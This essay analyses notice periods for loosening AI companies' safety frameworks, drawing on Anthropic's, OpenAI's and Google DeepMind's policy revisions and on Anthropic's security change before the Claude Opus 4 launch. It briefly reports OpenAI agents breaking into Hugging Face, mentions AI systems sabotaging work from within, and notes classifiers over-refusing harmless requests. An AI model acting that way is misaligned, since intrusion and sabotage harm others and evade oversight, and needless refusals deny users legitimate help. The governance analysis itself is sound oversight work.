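# Notice periods for loosening AI safety commitments: length, restarts and pending launches

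## How AI safety frameworks are changed today, and what a notice period would add

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what protections it will have in place if it finds them. Most companies that publish one are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These policies began as voluntary documents, and a developer can rewrite its own whenever it likes. Under a notice period, a developer that wanted to weaken its framework would have to publish the weaker version and then wait a minimum number of days before acting on it.

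METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the revisions of 2026, lists twelve developers with a published policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Legislators have since built laws on these frameworks, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance.

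### What a framework requires

Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, or harmful behaviour by it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then hold the model under stricter security, and may not release it outside the company until the safeguards against misuse meet a matching standard. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted users.

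OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and collects the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Before deciding this, it can ask for deeper work, such as trials by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could still occur and how well each safeguard works against them. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

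A change to the framework can move the threshold, require fewer tests, lower the standard for the safeguards or give the decision to someone else.

### Loosening, tightening and mixed revisions

A loosening is a framework change that permits something the old text forbade, or requires less than it did. A tightening does the reverse. If OpenAI raised its High threshold to cover only models that help trained chemists, that would be a loosening, because OpenAI could then release a model without the High safeguards if it was useful only to novices. Adding a new category of danger would be a tightening.

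A notice period makes sense only for loosening, because delaying a tightening would hold back stronger protection for no benefit. Any notice rule therefore has to distinguish loosening from tightening, and real revisions are often hard to classify.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, shows how difficult it can be to classify a revision as tightening or loosening. It made five changes, several of them to the Risk Reports in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models every three to six months. One change tightens the policy by requiring Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, each redaction in the public version of a report, though the company says its previous report already met this requirement. Two others loosen the policy by letting Anthropic share the fully unredacted report with as few as 200 employees, rather than all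 staff with regular clearance, and describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A further change, which Anthropic calls a clarification, lets it divide an unredacted report among several outside reviewers, as long as each part reaches at least one of them.

The remaining change concerns the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now states that steady or slowing progress in AI would not cross it, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company says the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, where each gain speeds up the next, and that the earlier wording did this badly. Anthropic may well be right, but a reader who took the old wording to cover such a case would call the change a loosening, and that view is also reasonable.

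If only loosening has to wait, a developer has a motive to describe doubtful changes as clarifications. The labels are already imprecise without such a rule. Anthropic described version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, as mostly clarificatory while acknowledging some substantive changes to the same threshold. A notice rule could treat a doubtful change as a loosening unless the developer can show that it permits nothing the old text ruled out. It could also split a mixed revision, so that the stricter clauses apply at once and the weaker ones wait. Splitting fails when two clauses depend on each other, as when a developer tests less often in exchange for testing more thoroughly.

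A developer can sometimes loosen its safeguards without changing the text of its framework. OpenAI's framework lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework sets no deadline for the acknowledgement.

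Anthropic keeps many of its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, was complete on October 6, 2026, and was removed from the Roadmap on October 19. A notice rule that covered only the framework document would not apply when Anthropic modifies a Roadmap goal or removes a completed one.

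### Who may change a framework, and when the public learns of it

At Anthropic, changes to the safety framework are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out. The Board of Directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the Board. Anthropic commits to publishing the new version "prior to or on its effective date". Because it can publish on the day the new version takes effect, the guaranteed notice is zero days.

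Earlier versions required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect. Version 1, of September 2023, required Board approval after consultation with the Trust, and committed Anthropic to recording any update in the public document before implementing it. Version 2, which ran from October 2024 to February 2026, also had the public text change before the new rules took effect. The phrase "prior to or on" was introduced in version 3. None of the changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 mentions the clause, which suggests that it arrived with the general rewrite of February 2026. The difference in timing is slight, since a gap of an hour would have met the older wording, but the new wording removed the assurance that outsiders could read a change before it applied.

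Anthropic's practice is consistent with a notice period of zero. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists each version with its effective date and explains each revision in a dated entry. From version 2.0 to version 3.3, every entry has the same date as the revision it announces took effect. The entry headings might simply repeat the effective date, so they do not prove same-day publication, but nothing on the page indicates that an earlier draft was open to the public.

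Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, gives the public even less. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group, so the group can't block a change by withholding its view. The Board may reverse the decision afterwards. OpenAI commits to reviewing the document at least once a year, but the clause on updates sets no deadline for publishing a change and requires no wait before one takes effect. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a new version, after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

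Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The company's public page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four versions since May 2024, seven to nine months apart, and says the company will continue to develop the document as it identifies new and emerging risks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin, with much left to internal judgement and little accountability to outsiders. It also notes that version 3.1 was the only one of the four published without a press release.

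California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the modified version, with a justification, within 30 days after the change. Because the developer can publish after the change takes effect, the law does not impose any delay.

OpenAI has copied this timing into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document maintained to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also has separate documents for complying with SB 53. Because both companies keep their original voluntary promises in a different policy from the one written for regulators, a notice rule would have to name the documents it covers.

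None of these arrangements guarantees outsiders a chance to object while the old text still applies. A participant in a 2025 forum exchange suggested a comment period for that purpose, after Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before launching its model Claude Opus 4.

### The dates a notice rule must fix

A notice period runs from the date a change is published to the date it takes effect. How much it constrains a developer in practice depends on where those dates fall in a model's development and deployment.

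| Date | What happens | What turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer makes the proposed text public | The notice period begins |
| Effective date | The new text starts to govern decisions | The old text stops applying, except to any models the rule exempts |
| Start of training | The developer begins to train a model | A model can count as pending from here on |
| Safety evaluation | Staff test the model against the thresholds | A changed threshold can change the result |
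| Release decision | Leadership approves or refuses the launch | A changed safeguard standard can change the answer |
| Launch | People outside the company get access | Outsiders can see the date for themselves |

A pending model is one in training, in testing or awaiting launch when the developer proposes a loosening. Suppose a developer publishes a loosening on March 1 with 30 days' notice, and it takes effect on March 31. A model that has been in training since December finishes its safety evaluation on March 18, gets leadership's approval on March 25 and launches on April 2. If the rule applies the terms in force at launch, the model gets the weaker terms. If it applies the terms in force at the release decision, the model gets the old terms, because leadership approved it six days before the loosening took effect. If it applies the terms in force when training started, the model gets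 the old terms even if its launch slips to the summer.

The developer controls most of this calendar. If the rule depended on the date of the release decision, leadership could delay its meeting by a week, to April 1, and approve the model under the new text. The start of training is harder to manipulate because it has already passed when the change is proposed, but it is also harder to define. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it build better models with less training than before, and so release them more often. If a developer makes a new model by training an older one further, it could plausibly name more than one starting date.

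Some safeguards also apply before launch. OpenAI's High standard for security applies while a model is under development. The "Critical" threshold, which is above High, covers abilities that could open a new route to severe harm. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Loosening the security rules or the Critical threshold could therefore change what a developer may do with a model months before anyone outside the company has access to it. A notice rule based only on launches would miss the point at which such a change first mattered.

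Outsiders also cannot check most of these dates. They can see the publication and launch dates, but they learn when evaluation finished or when leadership decided only if the developer discloses it. A rule that depends on an internal date must therefore require the developer to record and publish that date.

### The case for and against delay rules

Lawmakers have long used timing rules to restrain themselves. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for instance, delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) argues that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content. It also argues that timing rules do, and should, reduce agency problems, both within the legislature and between the legislature and the public, and mitigate "deliberative pathologies".

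An agency problem arises when one party decides on behalf of another but has interests of its own. Congressional pay is a simple case. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, members can vote for a raise, but they cannot collect it until voters have had a chance to remove them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's safety policy. They also make the final determination on each Risk Report and on the deployment plans that follow from it. The Board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on risks that other developers already create. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes management's final decisions on both framework changes and launches. The people under pressure to release a model can therefore also propose, or even decide, to relax a condition that blocks its release. With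 a long enough notice period, the relaxed condition would take effect too late to help the model that prompted the change.

The deliberative argument for a notice period is that a group working to a deadline can overlook a flaw that a fresh reader would quickly spot. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out that a phrase about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer either to the growth of AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic fixed the wording in version 3.1, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect. With a notice period, the same readers could have raised the point while the older policy was still in force. The ambiguity seems to have done no damage, and it is evidence only that outside readers find flaws, not that they would find a serious one in every draft.

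Some loosening is right, however, because a test has proved useless or a feared danger has not materialised, and each day of notice then prolongs a mistake. Gersen and Posner add that timing distributes burdens and benefits between groups as well as over time. With AI, users would wait longer for a useful model, while a rival without a notice rule could launch in the meantime. Anthropic made a related argument for its 2026 rewrite, that if one developer pauses while others press ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is strongest against a notice period that a single company adopts alone, and much weaker against a law that binds every frontier developer, at least within one country.

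A delay can also change how developers write their commitments. A company that expects to wait months to relax a commitment has reason to make it vague or move it to a document the rule does not cover. An exception for emergencies could also let developers avoid the wait, because a developer with a launch at stake can usually describe its situation as urgent.

During a notice period, the public could not vote out an AI company's board as it can a member of Congress. Employees could object, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Customers, journalists and regulators could also press the company to reconsider. But under Anthropic's present procedure, the Board approves a change before it takes effect, and most likely before the public sees it, so its members would be hearing objections to a decision they had already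 made. A notice period would be more useful if the Board took its final vote at the end, after seeing the objections. Even without such a step, it would warn outsiders and keep the old terms in force for a while.

Whether a notice rule is worth having depends on how it answers four questions:

- How many days should pass between the publication of a loosening and its effective date?
- If the developer amends its proposal during that time, does the count go back to day one (a full restart), does the amendment add a shorter wait or restart the wait only for the clause it alters (a partial restart), or does the original date stand?
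- Does the loosening apply to pending models, or do they stay under the text that was in force when the developer proposed it?
- What do the developer and everyone else lose when a justified loosening has to wait?

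## Anthropic's 2024 revision and the cost of delaying a justified loosening

A notice period does the most harm when it delays a justified loosening. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, contains a plausible example of such a loosening. Anthropic doubled the time allowed between rounds of safety tests because it had found that the old schedule made the tests worse. Other changes in that version are harder to defend.

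### From three months to six

Anthropic's original policy, of September 2023, required it to test its models for dangerous abilities on two schedules. Anthropic had to run the tests each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is a measure of the computing power used to train a model that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic also had to test every three months, because further fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a new training run.

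The fourfold interval between tests included a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the level that concerned the company. A model that passed could then increase its effective compute fourfold before the next round of tests and still be below that level.

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month limit to six months. It now "routinely" does a preliminary check to see whether a model has reached either limit since its last full assessment. If it has, staff carry out another full assessment, ideally finishing within about a month. Roughly seven months could therefore pass between completed assessments, compared with three under the old text.

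Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin because it judged the science of testing too immature to support such a precise figure. Staff instead informally forecast how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval without the margin that had justified it, which may matter more than the change to the testing calendar.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Alongside the new policy, it published a review of its first year, which listed four lapses. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first updating the policy, as one reading of the policy required. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting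 it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It had used the three extra days to improve the tests. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that its staff needed a better way to track compliance.

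Only one of the four lapses concerns the schedule, and a three-day delay is weak evidence for adding three months between tests. The missing techniques are better evidence, since a rushed team would plausibly skip them, but so would an understaffed team. Anthropic published no comparison of tests done on the two schedules, so its case depends on its own account of how its teams worked. The change is still defensible because Anthropic's models were well below the thresholds in its tests, which makes a long gap between tests less dangerous.

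### Which changes critics accepted

Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the old and new texts in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), on the day of the change. He thought six months was fine for the time being. Once models were closer to being dangerous, he wanted tests of each final model before release, though he acknowledged that such tests delay launches and tempt companies to rush.

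Stein-Perlman objected to the word "routinely", which sets no frequency. If Anthropic made its preliminary check every two months, it could check at five and a half months, find that the six-month limit had not passed, and not check again until seven and a half. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was the intention but wanted the text to say so. Another commenter defended the change, arguing that the new rule fixes when tests start, whereas the old one fixed when they had to finish, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take.

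Critics also disagreed about the safeguards. Version 1.0 listed specific measures for ASL-3, the stronger protections that Anthropic would need for more dangerous models. Version 2.0 describes what the protections must achieve and leaves Anthropic to argue that they do. Stein-Perlman at first found the new security standard too vague. He changed his mind after another reader pointed out that it specified more exactly which attackers Anthropic had to keep out, and he came to agree that committing to specific measures in advance would waste resources.

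He remained unhappy that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough, and wanted strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee answered that no outside body could yet do such an audit. A METR employee partly disagreed, saying that METR's capacity was limited but companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

The change to the autonomy threshold drew the sharpest criticism. Under version 1.0, a model that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to self-replication would have needed ASL-3 protection. Version 2.0 made this level of ability a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test further and speed up its preparations. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the announcement, objected that the trigger for stronger protection now depended on the judgement of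 executives with a strong incentive to launch. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives' role was to approve or reject a case staff had already made. The critic withdrew those two points but maintained that Anthropic had replaced a fairly objective pass mark with an opaque internal process.

That remaining objection is sound. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it no longer believed these abilities required ASL-3, but it gave no evidence there for the change of view.

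Version 2.0 also dropped a 2023 promise without listing the change in the policy's changelog. Anthropic had promised that before training any model that needed ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would give early warning of it. Version 2.0 committed Anthropic only to adding the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and testing against them before deploying such a model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* later reported that the main version history did not flag the change either, although a marked-up comparison linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic responded that its policy by then did define ASL-4 thresholds, and Obsolete replied that the early-warning tests were still missing. With a notice period, readers could have found the omission while the promise was still in force.

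Splitting version 2.0 so that only its weaker clauses had to wait would have worked badly for the testing interval. The new policy lengthens that interval but also makes each assessment more demanding, because staff must make a positive case in writing that a model is well below every threshold. During the notice period, staff would have had to do these fuller assessments on the old three-month schedule, which is the combination Anthropic was trying to avoid.

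### What is lost while a good change waits

The most obvious loss is a delayed launch. Anthropic's first policy required the company to pause training if a test raised an alarm and the next level of protection wasn't ready. If staff then found that the test had been too cautious, they had to write new tests and update the policy before training could resume. A 30-day notice period would have kept a model that Anthropic had already judged safe idle for another month. This is an inference from the policy's text. Anthropic's review of its first year mentions no such pause, though OpenAI reported costs from a pause of its own in 2026. The critic of the autonomy change worried that the clause allowing new tests let Anthropic move a red line after a model had crossed it. Notice would therefore be most burdensome in a situation where outsiders have good reason to want it.

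The loss of staff time is better documented, though the evidence comes from people inside Anthropic. The company complained about the three-month schedule. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that work on the ASL-3 security standard concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave the company's systems, and worries that more ordinary security work suffered. He helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The extra work during the 2024 interval would have been small, because calendar deadlines came three months apart and a notice period shorter than that would have forced at most one more round of tests.

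Delay can also deny users legitimate help. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic runs automated filters, called classifiers, that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky reports that these filters sometimes block harmless requests and that customers ask for exemptions, but he gives no figures. If Anthropic had to wait a month to relax a standard that was too strict, the filters would keep blocking those customers' harmless requests in the meantime. But Anthropic can already grant exemptions and adjust its filters without rewriting the policy, so a notice rule would cause only part of this loss.

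A developer stuck with a bad rule may be tempted to break it quietly. The closest documented examples are Anthropic's late tests and substituted tasks, but they are weak examples because the company disclosed both. Stein-Perlman had also accused Anthropic of misdescribing the autonomy threshold, but withdrew the accusation after a reader went through the wording.

A subtler danger is that staff follow the rule but let it bias their judgement. Karnofsky writes that, under the policy in force until February 2026, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. A notice period would prolong such pressure by its own length.

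In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that openly dropping a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and is especially preferable to silently changing the policy just before a release. This argument supports making open revision easy, but it also supports a notice period, which directly addresses last-minute changes.

The last drawback of a notice period is that it gives developers an incentive to write weak thresholds at the start. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy had he known that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. This is one person's hindsight, and he is complaining about a general hostility to loosening, which is harder to plan around than a fixed wait. He had pushed for the 2026 rewrite for about a year, so 30 days' notice would have lengthened the process by about a twelfth.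 Whether so short a wait would lead developers to weaken their first drafts is debatable, but a wait of many months would be more likely to.

### When notice is worth its cost

The case for making a loosening wait depends on how these losses compare with the harm that notice could prevent. A simple model needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the loosening is warranted.
- *c* is the cost of each day's wait.
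- *N* is the length of the notice period in days.
- *q* is the chance that notice stops or repairs the loosening if it is a bad one.
- *H* is the harm that stopping or repairing it would avoid.

If the loosening is warranted, waiting costs *c* × *N*. This happens with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *c* × *N*. If it is not warranted, which has probability 1 − *p*, notice catches it with probability *q* and avoids harm *H*. Notice therefore pays when

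(1 − *p*) × *q* × *H* > *p* × *c* × *N*.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *q* gives the smallest harm that would justify the wait:

*H* > (*p* × *c* × *N*) / ((1 − *p*) × *q*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loosening has an 80% chance of being warranted, each day of delaying a warranted loosening costs $5 million, the notice period is 30 days, and notice has a 10% chance of catching a bad change. The expected cost of the delay is 0.8 × $5 million × 30, or $120 million. The chance that the loosening is bad and that notice catches it is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. For the notice period to be worth its expected cost, the harm avoided by catching a bad change must exceed $120 million divided by 0.02, which is $6 billion.

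The table changes one number at a time. All of the figures are invented.

| Case | Expected cost of waiting | Harm needed to justify notice |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $120 million | $6 billion |
| *q* falls to 1% | $120 million | $60 billion |
| *q* rises to 50% | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| *c* falls to $1 million | $24 million | $1.2 billion |
| *c* falls to $50,000 | $1.2 million | $60 million |
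| *p* falls to 50% | $75 million | $1.5 billion |
| *p* rises to 95% | $142.5 million | $28.5 billion |
| *N* rises to 90 days, with *q* unchanged | $360 million | $18 billion |

The developer and its critics will often disagree about *p*. If a company is 95% sure of its proposal and a critic is only 50% sure, their figures for the required harm will differ by a factor of 19, even if they agree on everything else.

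The $6 billion is easier to judge against the disasters that the policies are meant to prevent. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs $200 billion, the base case requires a bad loosening to raise its probability by at least three percentage points. A change in how often staff test models well below the thresholds is unlikely to have that large an effect. Removing the main protection from a model that could help someone build a weapon would be more likely to.

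The daily cost of delay matters just as much, and it is close to zero when nothing is waiting for the new text. In October 2024, Anthropic held all its models to its baseline level of protection, and its announcement mentioned no launch held up by the three-month rule. Keeping that rule a little longer would mainly have cost staff time. If this came to $50,000 a day, the required harm would be $60 million, which is the expected loss from a 0.03 percentage point rise in the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe.

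Even when a model is on its way, the full cost applies only to the days it sits idle. If a developer publishes a loosening 20 days before a model is ready, a 30-day notice delays the launch by 10 days. In the base case, this cuts the expected cost to $40 million and the required harm to $2 billion. Developers can therefore avoid most of the cost by publishing early if they see the problem coming, but they often discover that a test is overcautious only when a model triggers it.

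A longer notice period also gives people more time to find faults, so *q* should rise with *N*, but probably by less each week. Extending the base case from 30 days to 60 would cost another $120 million. If the extra month raised *q* from 10% to 12%, the extension would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded $30 billion, five times what the first month required. On these numbers, a short notice period could be justified even if extending it is not.

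The model assigns no cost to delaying a bad loosening, because society loses nothing when a bad change comes late, but the developer loses revenue whether the loosening is good or bad. Counting the full $150 million raises the required harm to $7.5 billion. The model also leaves out the benefit of delaying by a month the damage from a bad loosening that survives the notice period. Finally, it leaves out the incentive to write weak thresholds, which comes from having a rule at all and does not depend on any single proposal.

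### What faster drug review gained and lost

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety frameworks. Economists have tried to measure them for drug approvals, where a faster decision gets useful drugs to patients sooner but may also let harmful ones through.

Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency has targets for how quickly it decides on applications. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated what the faster decisions were worth. They combined data on US drug sales with the FDA's review time for each drug and, for drugs later withdrawn, the time until withdrawal. They calculated how much manufacturers and consumers gained from earlier access, then converted the money into an equivalent number of years of life.

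They found that faster review was worth $14 billion to $31 billion in total, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs submitted under the first two Acts and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They blamed faster review for every withdrawal and assumed that no patient had benefited from the drugs. Even so, they put the loss at no more than about 56,000 life-years, so the estimated gain was 2.5 to 5.5 times the maximum loss. A related summary by Philipson and Sun gives a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

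In terms of the break-even condition, the study compares the harm from waiting for good drugs with the harm from bad ones. The result favours speed, but the estimate of harm from bad drugs is much less secure than the label "upper bound" suggests, because it relied on voluntary reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies, and such reports miss many cases.

Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 after evidence that it caused heart attacks, shows how much this can matter. The voluntary reports implied 1,349 deaths, while estimates based on patient records from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, imply between 38,720 and 61,600. At the study's figure of 16.2 years lost per death, even the lower Kaiser-based estimate means about 627,000 life-years lost, twice the study's highest estimate of the gain. An FDA official dismissed the larger death estimates as coming from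 a model built on assumptions, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx under the slower system too. But if those estimates are roughly right, Vioxx alone cost more life-years than quicker decisions had saved over several years.

The same could happen with AI, where a single bad loosening might do more harm than many justified delays. The study's numbers do not apply to AI, however, because drug regulators can count prescriptions, deaths and withdrawals across many products, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate *H*. FDA staff also examine evidence during a drug review and can refuse approval, whereas outsiders may have little evidence to examine during a notice period, and the developer can ignore their objections. A month of notice may therefore catch fewer mistakes than a month of drug review, which would lower *q* and raise the harm needed to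 justify the wait.

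## Anthropic's security change days before the launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic did not mention any launch that depended on its 2024 revision. But in May 2025, it narrowed a security requirement eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that requirement. Critics suspected that the company had weakened the requirement because it could not meet it. A 30-day notice period would have kept the old requirement in force on launch day.

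The requirement belonged to ASL-3, the tier of safeguards above Anthropic's baseline, ASL-2. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, meant to stop people misusing a model, and a security standard, meant to stop people stealing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on other machines, without Anthropic's filters or monitoring.

### The dates

| Date in 2025 | Event |
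|---|---|
| March 31 | Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy takes effect |
| May 14 | Version 2.2 takes effect, with a narrower security standard |
| May 22 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |
| May 23 | An AI safety researcher objects to the change on a public forum |
| May 26 | Another forum member partly defends late changes, then suggests a comment period |
| June 13 | A 30-day notice period starting on May 14 would have ended |

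Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and activated the ASL-3 standard as part of the launch. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the ASL-3 announcement to the same day.

It is less clear when the public could first read version 2.2. Anthropic had promised to post each new version before it took effect, so the text should have been online by May 14, but its list of versions gives only the effective date. Outsiders had access by launch day, because an Obsolete article written that day cited the May 14 update. If Anthropic posted the text on May 14, outsiders had eight days to read it before the launch, but the new terms already applied.

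An Anthropic spokesperson rejected Obsolete's suggestion that the company could update its policy at any time, citing its process for approving changes. That process has no minimum waiting period.

### What Anthropic narrowed

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights. These include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, as well as state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

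Before May 14, the only employees the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state is involved.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider, against whom Anthropic must still protect the weights, has neither persistent nor temporary access. An employee who has no access today but is allowed to request it fits both definitions, and it is unclear from the footnote whether the standard covers that employee.

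Anthropic called the revision minor and justified it separately for two capability thresholds. The lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use such weapons. Anthropic argued that the danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's protections) than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore add little risk.

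The other threshold covers models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company's main worry with these models was that an AI system might sabotage Anthropic's work from within, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

The day after the launch, Greenblatt (2024) disputed both arguments in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a forum thread he started in 2024 and was still adding to in 2025. He pointed out that people might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely enough to reach those who wanted a weapon. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 security has to be sufficient until a model reaches the next tier of thresholds, where it could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Greenblatt thought the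 narrower standard was far too weak for models close to those thresholds.

He was less worried about Opus 4 itself. He had some sympathy for the view that theft matters little at the lower weapons threshold, and did not think somewhat weaker security for this model was a big deal for the time being. Opus 4 came under ASL-3 because of that threshold, so Anthropic's explanation is strongest for the model it was about to launch. The explanation is much weaker for the research threshold, and Anthropic could have limited the new exclusion to weapons.

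Greenblatt also questioned whether the change was minor. Anthropic did not say how many employees could access "systems that process model weights" or what the phrase meant. If it covered everyone who worked with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff. Outside criminals, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt therefore doubted that Anthropic could keep them out without also guarding against what such an employee could do. He added that employees can judge security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, and that a standard that doesn't cover theft by employees makes it harder for them to complain.

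Anthropic did have some protection against this kind of attack. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. One hijacked account is therefore less likely to expose the weights. Anthropic also promised in its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The change may have been smaller in practice than in the text, but the text determines what Anthropic must do if such controls become inconvenient.

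### Whether Anthropic met the old standard

More seriously, Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been violating its policy before changing it. He asked why the company would lower its security standard just before launch if its security already met the old one.

Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 a precaution because it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed that level of protection. But under its policy, Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so the security standard seems to have been mandatory once the company reached that conclusion. Anthropic has not published the date when it did so.

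Greenblatt acknowledged several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. It might have deleted copies of the weights held outside secure storage. A late security review might have found a weakness, which the company then covered with temporary protections until it changed the policy. Anthropic might also have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after May 14, but that would have been no more than eight days before launch. Greenblatt thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the requirement was weaker.

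Anthropic's security report describes more than 100 new controls and puts the share of staff working on security at 5.2%, just inside the 5–10% the policy anticipated. But it assesses all of this against version 2.2 of the policy and does not mention whether the same controls would have satisfied version 2.1. The timing is a good reason to ask whether Anthropic broke its policy, but it is not evidence that the company did.

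### Whether a late loosening can be honest

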